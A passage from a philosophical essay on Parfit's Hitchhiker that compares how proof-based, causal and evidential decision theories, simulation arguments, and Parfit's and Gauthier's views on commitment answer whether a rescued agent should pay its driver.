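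Löb's theorem also limits how far an agent in the desert can rely on reasoning it will do later in the city. If it will use the same axioms there, it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves there will be true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that this obstacle held up work on logical agents that keep their properties over time, but that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

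### The hitchhiker as a five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10, yet a plausible design makes it take the $5. The same thing can happen at the cash machine. Here is the agent with the world it faces after its rescue:

```
def universe():
    if agent() == "pay":    return -1000
    if agent() == "refuse": return 0

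def agent():
    for each pair of figures (x, y) on the list:
        if there is a proof that
             agent() == "pay"    implies universe() == x
             and agent() == "refuse" implies universe() == y:
            if x > y: return "pay"
            else:     return "refuse"
```

Each program can refer to the other through quining. To avoid an endless search, assume the agent has a device that correctly tells it whether a statement has a proof. The agent knows its own list, and the first pair on it is (−1,000, −1,000,000). Call the corresponding statement S: paying yields −$1,000 and refusing yields −$1,000,000. The second half looks false, because refusing yields $0. But S has a proof:

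1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. S is first on the list, so the agent stops there. Since −1,000 is more than −1,000,000, it pays.
3. Because it pays, the universe returns −1,000, so the first half of S is true.
4. Because it pays, "the agent refuses" is false. In ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's axioms are enough to prove this, because it follows from the text of the two programs.
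6. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.

The agent therefore pays. It has made no logical error, because everything it proved is true, but the claim about refusing is true only because the agent won't refuse. Demski and Garrabrant call such an argument a spurious proof.

Now suppose the list begins with (−1,000,000, 0). The same six steps prove that paying yields −$1,000,000 and refusing yields $0, so the agent refuses. The two proofs can't both exist for the same agent unless its axioms are inconsistent, so the order of the list determines which one exists.

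Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly how the order matters for a similar class of agents. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy that looks best from before its observations. Benson-Tilsen's agents have a separate list of possible payoffs for each act, accept the first one that they can prove, and then compare. With the city's payoffs, such an agent pays only if the first figure that it tries for refusing is below −$1,000 and also below the first figure that it tries for paying:

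| First figure tried for paying | First figure tried for refusing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pays |
| −$1,000 | $0 | Refuses |
| −$2,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | Refuses |

The proof of S would work just as well with −$2,000 in place of −$1,000,000, or if no driver had ever predicted anything. Someone who thinks that the hitchhiker should pay may still welcome S, because "If I refused, I would lose a million" sounds like the thought that a refuser would have died in the desert. We can test S by putting REFUSER in the agent's place, and the universe program then returns $0 rather than −$1,000,000. If the program also included the desert and a perfect driver, it would return −$1,000,000 for REFUSER, and S would have a legitimate proof. S is worded the same in both cases, so an agent can't tell from the statement alone whether it has learned anything about the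 driver.

This test suggests an easy remedy in which the agent works out how other programs would do in its place. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that this would evaluate policies correctly in this setting, but wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognize copies of themselves. Demski and Garrabrant add that we can easily swap programs in and out because we wrote the problem with a slot for the agent, while an agent inside the world has to find that slot itself.

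Looking for short proofs first is unreliable, even though an honest proof for these two programs takes only a few lines. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a LessWrong post by cousin_it (2012), explains why. If working out what happens after a refusal takes a very long calculation, an honest proof has to include it, while a spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent never refuses. The post also describes an agent that accepts proofs from an outside source and acts on any it finds valid. A malicious source can use such proofs to make the agent take the worse option, so a driver with the right proof could collect her $1,000 at the cash machine from an agent like this.

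People rarely have this problem. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may think, absurdly, that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still takes the $10. The formal agent has an equally absurd belief about taking the $10, so it takes the $5 and never finds out that the belief is wrong.

### Doing the opposite of what one proves

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to this work, proposed a repair. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't perform some act. If it can, it performs that act immediately. With only two options, the agent therefore refuses if it proves that it will pay, and pays if it proves that it will refuse. This is called "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

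If the agent's axioms prove only truths, it will never have to carry out the threat. A proof that it won't refuse would make it refuse, which would make the proof's conclusion false, so no such proof can exist. The agent therefore can't dismiss an act by first proving that it won't perform it. Step 2 of the argument for S no longer follows, because the agent can't prove that the chicken rule won't apply before it compares −1,000 with −1,000,000.

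With the rule in place, the agent in the city finds the correct payoffs, −$1,000 for paying and $0 for refusing, and refuses. A driver who assumes that the agent's axioms are sound can predict the refusal, but the agent cannot prove it. The rule enforces a version of the weak thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, because the agent never becomes certain of its choice by proof before making it.

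Benson-Tilsen proved that this is the only search strategy that guarantees the agents in that model the best available result. An agent follows it by trying the highest possible payoff first for every act. If it could prove that it wouldn't refuse, it could also prove that refusing yields that payoff, and it would then refuse, contrary to its first proof.

Benson-Tilsen is still uneasy about the rule, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

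### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits all of its results to Sam Eisenstat, presents a more serious difficulty. An agent wants to cross a bridge, which is worth +10 if it gets across. A troll will blow up the bridge, at a value of −10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Staying off the bridge is worth 0. In the simplest version, the dumb reason is that the agent's axioms are inconsistent, since it could then prove anything, including that crossing is wonderful. The agent takes whichever act has the highest payoff it can prove, which protects it from ordinary spurious proofs. It can still reason as follows:

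1. Suppose that I cross, and that there is a proof that crossing yields −10.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing yields something else. My axioms then prove two different payoffs for the same act, so they are inconsistent.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

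The agent doesn't cross the bridge. That choice itself is defensible, because the agent can't prove that its axioms are consistent and so can't prove that crossing is safe. But it is certain that crossing would make the bridge blow up, when it should be unsure.

The mistake is easier to see in a version with probabilities. This agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, stays put if it gives staying a probability of 0, and otherwise picks the act with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. The agent again concludes, by an argument like the one above, that crossing would be a disaster, however unlikely it thinks the rule is to apply. It would stay put even if an explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing raised it by 10. According to Demski, even an agent that learns from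 experience may, if it is of a certain kind, cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

One commenter thought it was sane for the agent to reason that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski answered with an example from chess. A player should work out where a move leads before concluding that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise her reasoning may be circular, since her own habit of avoiding the move may be all that makes it look mad. This seems to me a correct objection to the agent's certainty, but it doesn't settle what the agent should expect to happen on the bridge.

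Proof-based agents need something like the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but the troll exploits that rule. Demski suggests that a full account of logical counterfactuals might help, meaning an account of what to suppose when we imagine a fixed computation with a different output. Proof length won't provide that account. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* introduced an abstract version of Troll Bridge as a counterexample to the idea that short proofs pick out the genuine consequences of an act. Jessica Taylor claims that an agent avoids spurious proofs if it supposes that acting differently would mean having different code. Demski also considers the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard, and doesn't think that such cases are common. The driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker differs from the troll because she wants her $1,000 and doesn't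 care why the agent pays.

### Acts with probability zero

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can run into trouble with a simple division. The usual definition of the probability of an outcome U given an act A is

P(U | A) = P(U and A) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it will pay, then P(refuse) = 0, and the probability of any outcome given refusal is 0/0, which is undefined. Evidential decision theory needs these probabilities to evaluate refusing. The problem is hard to avoid in standard probability theory because every logical truth has a probability of 1. As Demski and Garrabrant note, an ideal reasoner that follows this rule and knows its own deterministic code should also know what it will do.

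Yudkowsky and Soares let their evidential agent ignore acts with probability 0. If the agent is certain at the cash machine that it will pay, it evaluates only paying, so it pays. If it is certain it will refuse, it refuses for the same reason. Its prediction comes true in both cases, whatever the payoffs are. Causal decision theory avoids this problem because it evaluates refusing by supposing an intervention that makes the agent refuse, which doesn't require dividing by the probability of refusal.

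Yudkowsky and Soares use the cosmic ray problem to show that an agent can still go wrong if it is never fully certain of its choice, as when possible hardware failures give every act some small probability. In their example, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose an evidential agent is sure that it will take the $1 unless a ray strikes. Taking the $100 would then be evidence of a ray, and would be worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so it takes the $1. Its fear is justified, because on the rare occasions when it does take the $100, it has been hit.

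The source of the agent's doubt about its choice matters more than the size. Suppose a ray strikes once in a million choices. If the agent also thinks there are more than about nine chances in a million that it will deliberately choose the $100, then taking the $100 is no longer strong enough evidence of a ray to deter it, and it takes the $100. Doubt about its hardware alone doesn't have this effect. At the cash machine, an agent that is sure it will pay unless its circuits fail, and that would need $5,000 of repairs if they did, would pay the $1,000 to avoid evidence of a failure. As with the spurious proof, its reason for paying has nothing to do with the driver.

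Another approach is to make the agent try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns their results. Demski and Garrabrant object that an act can have different results when it is a rare surprise than when it is a habit. For example, a hitchhiker might make the journey many times and randomly refuse to pay on one in a hundred visits to the city. The driver expects it to pay and keeps picking it up. The hitchhiker records $0 for every refusal and −$1,000 for every payment, so it learns to refuse habitually. The driver then starts leaving it in the desert.

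Some philosophers reply to the division problem by rejecting the definition and treating conditional probability as basic. Under axioms like Karl Popper's, a conditional probability can have a value even when the condition has probability 0. If we pick a point at random on a perfect sphere, the probability that it lies exactly on the equator is 0, yet it makes sense to say that a point on the equator has a 50% chance of being in the western hemisphere. Similarly, an agent could be certain that it will pay and still believe that refusing would leave it with $0.

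This reply works well for an agent that is certain of its choice from long experience of itself. Such an agent can keep sensible beliefs about what refusing would lead to, although the axioms don't require this. The reply helps less if the agent has proved from its code that it will pay and treats the proof as a matter of logic. "I refuse" is then a contradiction for the agent, and Popper's axioms assign every statement a probability of 1 given a contradiction. The agent would therefore be certain both that refusing leaves it with $0 and that refusing costs it $1,000,000.

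## Once in the city, is having been rescued a reason to pay?

In the city, the agent knows that the driver stopped for it. She usually stops only for agents that would pay, so even an agent that has never read its own code can infer something about it. Let p be the probability that the agent gave, in the desert, to having a program that pays. By Bayes' theorem, the rescue should change this to

P(would pay | rescued) = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.01(1 − p))

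| Probability in the desert | Probability after the rescue |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | about 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 |

The rescue raises the odds that the agent's program pays by a factor of 99. An agent that was already certain it would refuse to pay learns nothing about itself and concludes that the driver made a mistake.

Many people would pay out of gratitude, but the payoffs in this case give gratitude no value. The agent can infer from its rescue that it is 99% likely to pay, but this doesn't give it a reason to pay either, because paying still loses $1,000 and refusing still loses nothing. If it refuses, it keeps the money and learns that the driver misread it.

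The forecast's reliability also depends on the probability it started from. If half of all the agents that meet the driver would pay, then 99% of those she rescues would pay. But an agent that discovers it uses causal or evidential decision theory (CDT or EDT) should stop treating itself as a random member of that mixed group, because CDT and EDT agents don't pay.

### Why both theories refuse

CDT compares what the two acts would cause. Paying causes the loss of $1,000, and neither act can put the agent back in the desert:

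E(U | do(pay), in the city) = −$1,000
E(U | do(refuse), in the city) = $0

EDT might seem more likely to pay, because it counts good news as a reason and agents that pay usually survive. But the agent has already had that news. Given that it is in the city, its probability of having been left behind is 0 whichever act it performs:

E(U | pay, in the city) = 1 × (−$1,000) + 0 × (−$1,000,000) = −$1,000
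E(U | refuse, in the city) = 1 × $0 + 0 × (−$1,000,000) = $0

Yudkowsky and Soares get the same $1,000 difference for both theories in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, provided the EDT agent isn't already certain of its choice.

An agent that can do this calculation in the desert knows it will refuse to pay, but knowing this doesn't help unless it can change its code. According to Arbital, agents that follow either theory die in the desert.

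### Paying without knowing where one is

An EDT agent has one way to avoid this problem, which is not to find out that it has been rescued. Suppose the agent is so dazed by thirst that it can't tell whether it is in the driver's car or still on the sand, and it must now press "pay" or "refuse" on its phone. The payment goes through only if the agent is in the car. The driver has predicted, with 99% accuracy, which button the agent would press in this state.

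For EDT, pressing "pay" is now excellent news, worth −$10,990 against −$990,000 for "refuse". These are also the expected values for agents who pay and agents who refuse before anyone knows whether the driver will stop. CDT still recommends refusing, which is better by r × $1,000 for any probability r that the agent assigns to being in the car.

An EDT agent that could choose in advance would therefore pay up to $979,010 to be dazed when it decides. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells describes the equivalent choice with boxes, which he calls Viewcomb. The agent may look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. An EDT agent knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, so with a 90% accurate predictor it will pay up to $799,000 not to look. A CDT agent looks and takes both boxes.

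This seems damaging for EDT, but Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, judge a similar case less harshly. In that case, the agent pays to stop its later self from doing something it now expects to be bad for it, and it would prefer to commit itself for free if it could. They think EDT goes more clearly wrong when a prisoner pays to rig a light that warns of torture, since no later decision depends on the light and rigging it has no effect on the torture.

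I think an EDT agent can consistently pay while dazed, even if it would refuse once it could see that it was in the city. Someone might object that it should refuse now because it would refuse then. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, supports this kind of argument with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. In Pollock's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor bases its prediction on a gene, and the agent can pay $500 for a test that shows which variant of the gene it has. The agent would take both boxes after either result, so Neal and Pollock think it should save the $500 and take both boxes now. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that these are different problems, because the act is a symptom of what is in the box only before the test. That reply seems to me enough to defend paying while dazed, but it gives an agent that can see the city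 no reason to pay the driver.

### Tickles and metatickles

The dazed agent's choice is evidence about the driver only because the agent lacks some information about itself. Self-knowledge could supply that information and so screen off the correlation, meaning that the choice would be no further evidence about the driver. In a simple example from Wells, an observer puts the million in the box for people with blue eyes, and blue-eyed people tend to take one box. The agent's choice is evidence of its eye colour for someone who doesn't know that colour. If the agent already knows it, even EDT recommends taking both boxes.

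Philosophers worked out this idea for the smoking lesion problem. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. A simple EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. According to the "tickle defence", the lesion works by producing a craving, so once the agent has noticed the craving, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion.

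Not every cause produces a feeling that the agent can notice. The philosopher Ellery Eells therefore proposed a "metatickle", a proposition describing the agent's own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause can affect a rational agent's choice only through these. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in steps, where T is the metatickle, C the common cause, A the act and S the state of the world that the agent cares about:

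1. Given T, the cause makes no further difference to the act, so P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
2. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so given T, the act is no evidence about the cause.
3. The act was evidence about the state only through the cause, so P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

EDT then uses the same probabilities as CDT. The agent smokes, takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and presses "refuse" while dazed.

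Richard Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without mentioning a common cause. An agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation, and by then it can anticipate its choice, so the act itself gives it no further evidence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that neither Eells nor Jeffrey properly explained how deliberation produces this knowledge. Brian Skyrms had modelled deliberation as a loop in which the agent leans towards an act, treats its leaning as evidence about the world, recalculates the expected utilities and leans again. He found that this doesn't reliably make EDT agree with CDT. Huttegger changes one of the assumptions and gets agreement in Newcomb's problem, with conflicts remaining only when an agent expects to carry out its choices imperfectly. Khan shows that extending the agreement to every kind of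 problem requires more questionable assumptions.

These repairs would make the dazed agent worse off, since an EDT agent that understood itself well enough would refuse to pay and usually die. They change nothing for an agent that can see the city, because EDT already refuses to pay there, however little the agent knows about itself.

EDT can also pay despite its self-knowledge. In XOR blackmail, a case Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, a house may have termites that would cost its owner $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 if either the house has no termites and the owner will pay on receiving the letter, or it has termites and the owner won't pay. Once the letter has arrived, an owner who pays has no termites and loses $1,000, while one who refuses has termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore pays, even with perfect knowledge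 of its own motives. These losses match those of a rescued agent that pays and an agent left in the desert, but the owner still doesn't know whether the house has termites, whereas the agent in the city knows that it is safe.

### Reading the code and working out what it does

It is unclear whether an agent that has read its own source code has the self-knowledge Eells had in mind. The answer depends on how the driver makes her forecast and how far the agent has got in analyzing the code.

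Suppose the driver bases her prediction on the company that wrote the agent's program, and stops if most of the company's other programs pay. Neal describes a predictor of people that works this way. It sorts them into groups by ordinary facts and checks how other members of each group chose. If the dazed agent knows which company made it and how that company's other programs chose, it can make the driver's prediction itself. Its own choice then gives it no further evidence about whether she stopped, so EDT refuses to pay.

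Now suppose that the driver works out what the agent's program returns. The dazed agent has read all 10,000 lines of the program but hasn't finished analyzing them, and it thinks "pay" and "refuse" are equally likely. Knowing the text doesn't screen off the evidence, because if the agent pays, it learns that its program returns "pay", which means there is a 99% chance that it is in the car. An agent following EDT therefore pays, although it has all the information the driver had.

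If the agent finishes the analysis first and finds that the program returns "refuse", the evidence disappears. The agent could then pay only through a hardware fault, which the driver didn't foresee, so the chance of being in the car would still be 1%. Paying would be worth −$990,010 and refusing −$990,000.

An agent can't always finish analyzing its source code before it chooses. If the last line is "return whichever button has the higher evidential expected utility", working out what the program returns is the same as making the choice. Unless someone else tells the agent the result, its choice remains evidence about the driver while the choice is open. Eells's argument doesn't account for this possibility, because an agent can know its beliefs, desires and decision rule without yet knowing what they imply.

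The smoking lesion problem has a related flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if everyone in the population used EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not correlate with the lesion. The problem works only if the agent compares itself with people who choose differently and doesn't know that it is doing so. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. An EDT agent in the city that is 99% confident it will pay makes the same mistake, because its confidence comes from a population that includes agents unlike itself.

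### Would the agent stand by its decision?

Jeffrey also proposed a test called ratifiability. An agent should choose an act only if that act still looks best given that the agent has decided on it. The test separates the decision from the act because the agent might fail to carry out the decision. In applying it here, we assume that the driver predicted the decision.

In the city, paying fails. An agent that assumes it has decided to pay is still safely in the city, and would still gain $1,000 by refusing. An agent that assumes it has decided to refuse has no reason to change its mind. For the dazed agent, the figures are these:

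| The agent assumes it has decided to | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |
| Refuse | −$990,010 | −$990,000 |

Refusing is better in both rows, so only refusing is ratifiable. Without the ratifiability test, EDT would compare −$10,990 with −$990,000 and pay. The test therefore leaves EDT's refusal in the city unchanged and makes EDT refuse in the one situation where it would have paid.

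One independent reason to doubt the test, given by Isaacs and Levinstein, is that it sometimes rules out every option. In Death in Damascus, a woman must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people's movements well, is already waiting in the city where he expects her to be. Fleeing looks better if she assumes that she has decided to stay, and staying looks better if she assumes that she has decided to flee.

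### What if the agent is the driver's simulation?

So far, the agent in the city has been certain that it is there. That certainty may not be justified if the driver predicts the agent's choice by running a copy of its program. To find out what the agent would do, she has to give the copy the observation "in the city". It then seems to the copy that it is at a cash machine, while the real agent is still in the desert, and what the copy does causes the driver to stop or drive on.

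Neal made this argument about Newcomb's problem in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Functionalism holds that the right processing is enough for a conscious mind. If so, an accurate simulation of a person is conscious, and the person can't rule out being the simulation. Aaronson raises the same possibility in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) and suggests that reliable prediction may require a full copy of the person. Neal now concludes that CDT recommends taking one box if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts, and both boxes if she bases her prediction on what category of person the participant is.

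Let c be the agent's credence that it is the copy. The argument makes two assumptions:

- The copy cares about what happens to the real agent.
- Nothing that the copy can observe distinguishes it from the real agent.

If the agent is the copy, paying causes the rescue. This is worth $1,000,000 if the real agent will then refuse to pay, or $999,000 if it will pay. If the agent is the real one, paying only costs it $1,000. Suppose that the real agent will pay. CDT then recommends paying if

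c × $999,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

which is true whenever c is above 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If the real agent will refuse, the threshold is 1/1,001, which is slightly lower. An even chance of being the copy is far more than enough. With that credence, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is worth $499,500 more to a CDT agent than two-boxing. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that when one-boxing could multiply the payoff by 1,000, even a small chance of being in a simulation is enough.

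An imperfect driver needs a slightly more complicated model. Cooper and colleagues treat a 75% accurate predictor as one who runs a copy half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. Similarly, a 99% accurate driver could run a copy in 98% of cases and otherwise toss a coin. If she meets 100 agents that would all pay, she runs 98 copies and brings 99 agents to the city. Of the 197 agents and copies that would then believe they were in the city, 98 are copies, or about 50%. If all 100 would refuse, she still runs 98 copies but brings only one agent to the city, so 98 of the 99 are copies, or about 99%.

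The calculation counts every copy and every real agent equally, a method called "thirding". The rival method, "halfing", assigns a probability to each possible course of events, then divides that probability among the agents in it. For the 75% predictor, the chance of being the copy is one in three by thirding and one in four by halfing. For our driver, the two methods give almost the same figures, all far above 0.1%.

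So an agent that expects to refuse, and seems to be in the city, should be nearly certain that it is still in the desert. If it then follows CDT, it pays because the driver may not have rescued it yet, rather than because she has.

### Objections to the simulation argument

The assumption that the copy cares about the real agent is doubtful. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, which defends the argument for Newcomb's problem, acknowledges that it may fail here. A selfish copy that the driver will delete in a moment gains nothing by getting someone else rescued. Paying is then worthless if the agent is the copy and costs $1,000 if it isn't, so a CDT agent refuses at any credence below 1 that it is the copy. Whether a program's copy shares the original's goal may depend on how its utility function is written. It does if the function refers to the balance of a particular bank account,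 but not if the function refers to whatever happens to the program that is now running.

The copy must also be unable to tell that it is a simulation. If it noticed that the clock at the cash machine was wrong, it could pay in the simulation, while the real agent, seeing the right time, could refuse, and the driver's prediction would be wrong. She therefore has to simulate the city in enough detail to deceive an agent that may be looking for mistakes. An agent that can prove it is real has no reason to pay under CDT.

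The driver may not need a copy of the agent. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction requires simulation, but he is discussing human participants. A driver who has a program's code might prove what it returns without running it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify even with this kind of prediction, because it will match what the agent does. This is much harder to accept than the original argument. A copy at a simulated cash machine has the same observations as the agent, but a line in a proof doesn't observe anything, so it is hard to see how the agent could be unsure whether it is one.

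Cooper and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of problems, CDT with suitable beliefs about copies permits the policy that looks best in advance, but it can also permit much worse ones. A policy passes their test, a form of ratifiability, if an agent that expects to follow it would gain nothing by acting differently at the one point where it now finds itself. In one of their examples, a woman decides how often to cooperate with her twin. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 passes and is the best policy. Never cooperating also passes, and so does cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy of all.

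The hitchhiker avoids this trouble if the driver runs a single copy, because then only paying passes the test. But suppose she always runs three copies, each with its own source of random numbers, and stops if at least two of them pay. An agent that expects all the others to pay reasons that paying won't change the majority if it is a copy, and will cost it $1,000 if it is real. Always paying therefore fails the test. The best policy is to refuse about once in 6,000 times, which saves a little money at a very small risk of being left behind. Neal similarly found that a participant may do best to choose at random when the predictor runs several unreliable simulations. Always refusing also passes, because no copy can change the majority by paying on its own. A CDT agent that expects to refuse therefore has no reason to change its mind, and the driver leaves it in the desert.

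## Does a useful commitment make it rational to pay?

Being the kind of agent that pays is worth far more than the $1,000 it costs. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the payment itself rational, given that an agent already in the city gains nothing by paying.

### Parfit's rational irrationality

Parfit thought a useful commitment doesn't make paying rational. On the Self-interest Theory, the man in the desert should make himself trustworthy if he can, because this would be better for him, but handing over the reward once he is home would still be irrational. Parfit called this combination "rational irrationality".

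The theory may seem to fail by its own standard, since the disposition it ranks as most rational leaves the man stranded. Parfit replied that the theory doesn't require anyone to have the most rational disposition, and that it requires this man to get rid of his if he can. If he could change and doesn't, he has violated the theory. A doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate is not at fault if the patient stays and dies. The comparison fits less well if the man had no time to change, but then his trouble comes from being stuck with a bad disposition, not from following bad advice.

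Parfit argued that a theory of rationality can plausibly recommend becoming irrational, using a story based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. Opening it is dangerous too, because the robber may then kill the whole family so that they can't identify his car. The man takes a drug that makes him insane for a short time, and begs the robber to kill the children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit thought that any plausible theory would approve of taking the drug, even though what the man does under its influence is crazy.

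Perhaps the man in the desert could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep his promises even when doing so is worse for him. Under the Self-interest Theory, it would then be rational for him to acquire that belief, from a hypnotist if necessary. Parfit denied that this would support the belief. The belief contradicts the theory, so it is false if the theory is true. If the theory is false, its implications about what he should believe don't matter.

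### Gauthier's sincere assurance

The philosopher David Gauthier argued for many years that the payment is rational too. In his earlier work, he held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that serves the agent's interests. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he instead starts from what a person must believe to make a sincere commitment.

His example, adapted from David Hume, has the same structure as the hitchhiker case. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return. But the farmer is about to sell his land and retire to Florida, he doesn't care about his neighbour, and he is a poor liar. When his turn comes to help, he will have nothing to gain. Gauthier argues as follows:

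1. It is worth the farmer's while to give a sincere assurance that he will help, even if he then has to keep it.
2. He can't sincerely assure his neighbour that he will do something if he knows that he will have sufficient reason not to do it and will act on that reason.
3. So he must believe that he will have sufficient reason to help.
4. This reason can't be that helping will make the rest of his life go best. It is that helping belongs to the best whole course of action he can choose.

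The farmer would do even better to give the assurance sincerely and then break it. Gauthier accepts that the farmer could do both, but not that he could choose them together, because giving a sincere assurance includes intending to keep it.

One objection is that the farmer could give most weight to the whole plan now but to the single act later. Gauthier answers that if the farmer can foresee this change, he can't give the assurance now. Parfit used similar reasoning to show that the man in the desert can't decide to pay, but Gauthier uses it to show that we were wrong about what a rational person has reason to do.

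Another objection is that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do here. Gauthier replies that being rational doesn't limit someone's options the way a lack of strength or skill does. A rational person could help if he had sufficient reason to, so we can't use his rationality to explain why he has to do badly.

Gauthier doesn't think that every useful commitment is worth keeping. His later test asks, when the time comes to act, whether carrying out the plan leaves the agent better off than never having made it. Suppose an agent threatens to start a price war, which would cost it $10,000, unless a rival hands over $2,000. The rival refuses. The test treats this threat and the hitchhiker's commitment differently:

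| Plan | Result of carrying it out | Result of never having made it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the driver after the rescue | −$1,000 | −$990,000 on average |
| Start the price war after the threat fails | −$10,000 | $0 |

The hitchhiker should therefore pay, but the agent should not start the price war. If the agent can foresee this, it can't sincerely threaten to start one either. Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out a nuclear threat that had failed to deter an attack, so the test is a substantial retreat from that position.

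### The coconut

Parfit's main counterexample also involves a threat. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, however much this harms him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and uses it to make the other man his slave. The slave escapes by becoming a "threat-ignorer", who always ignores threats, however bad the result, so that threatening him is pointless and dangerous. One day the threat-fulfiller forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, so the threat-fulfiller sets off the bomb and they both die.

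It was rational to become a threat-ignorer, but Parfit thought it plainly irrational to die for a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that keeping the coconut was rational, then changed his view. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, distinguishes three principles that he might hold. It is rational to act on a disposition if the agent has good reason to believe:

- **A:** when acquiring it, that this will make its life go better.
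- **B:** when acting, that acquiring it did make its life go better.
- **C:** when acting, that having it now is making its life go better.

Principle B seems to handle the coconut case, because the threat-ignorer can now see that his disposition was a mistake. Parfit therefore changes the case so that the disposition saved the man's life some time ago. A rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. B still implies that he should keep it and die, because he has gained more from the disposition than he is about to lose. Gauthier's later test has the same problem, since dying now is better than having died earlier.

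Principle C avoids this result, but it doesn't imply that the hitchhiker should pay. Being trustworthy was useful in the desert, while the driver was making up her mind. In the city, the hitchhiker would do better to stop being trustworthy for a minute, keep the money, and then become trustworthy again.

| Principle | Hitchhiker in the city | Original coconut case | Coconut case with the earlier escape |
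|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pay | Keep the coconut and die | Keep the coconut and die |
| B | Pay | Give up the coconut | Keep the coconut and die |
| C | Refuse | Give up the coconut | Give up the coconut |

*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) discusses a similar problem that Mark Vorobej raised for nuclear deterrence. Before an attack, it is best to be disposed to retaliate, but after one it is best not to be. So even someone who judges acts by dispositions should not retaliate. If it is rational to intend only rational acts, as Gauthier holds, then it was not rational to intend retaliation either.

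MacIntosh agrees that Gauthier's argument fails but thinks retaliation can still be rational, because the agent should change its preferences. A hitchhiker could likewise come to prefer paying to keeping the money, and would then pay without going against its preferences. The hitchhiker would get home, but would no longer have the payoffs that make the case difficult.

### What can be said for Gauthier?

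A defender of Gauthier could say that the threat-ignorer needs a disposition with no exceptions. If he ignored threats only when this wasn't disastrous, the man with the bomb could make a disastrous threat. Parfit allows for this in his example. The death is then a rare downside of the only disposition that would have kept the threat-ignorer free, much as losing the $1,000 is a downside of being rescued. I think this is a good reason to acquire the disposition, but it doesn't show what the threat-ignorer should do if he finds, with the bomb about to go off, that he can hand over the coconut.

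Gauthier has a better case against Parfit's comparison with the drug. Parfit argues that a useful policy requires only the disposition or the intention, and that the resulting acts that are bad for the agent are unwelcome side effects. This is true of the man who takes the drug, because the robber has already seen him take it and doesn't need to see him do anything crazy. It is less clearly true of the hitchhiker, since the driver wants her $1,000 and stops because she foresees the payment.

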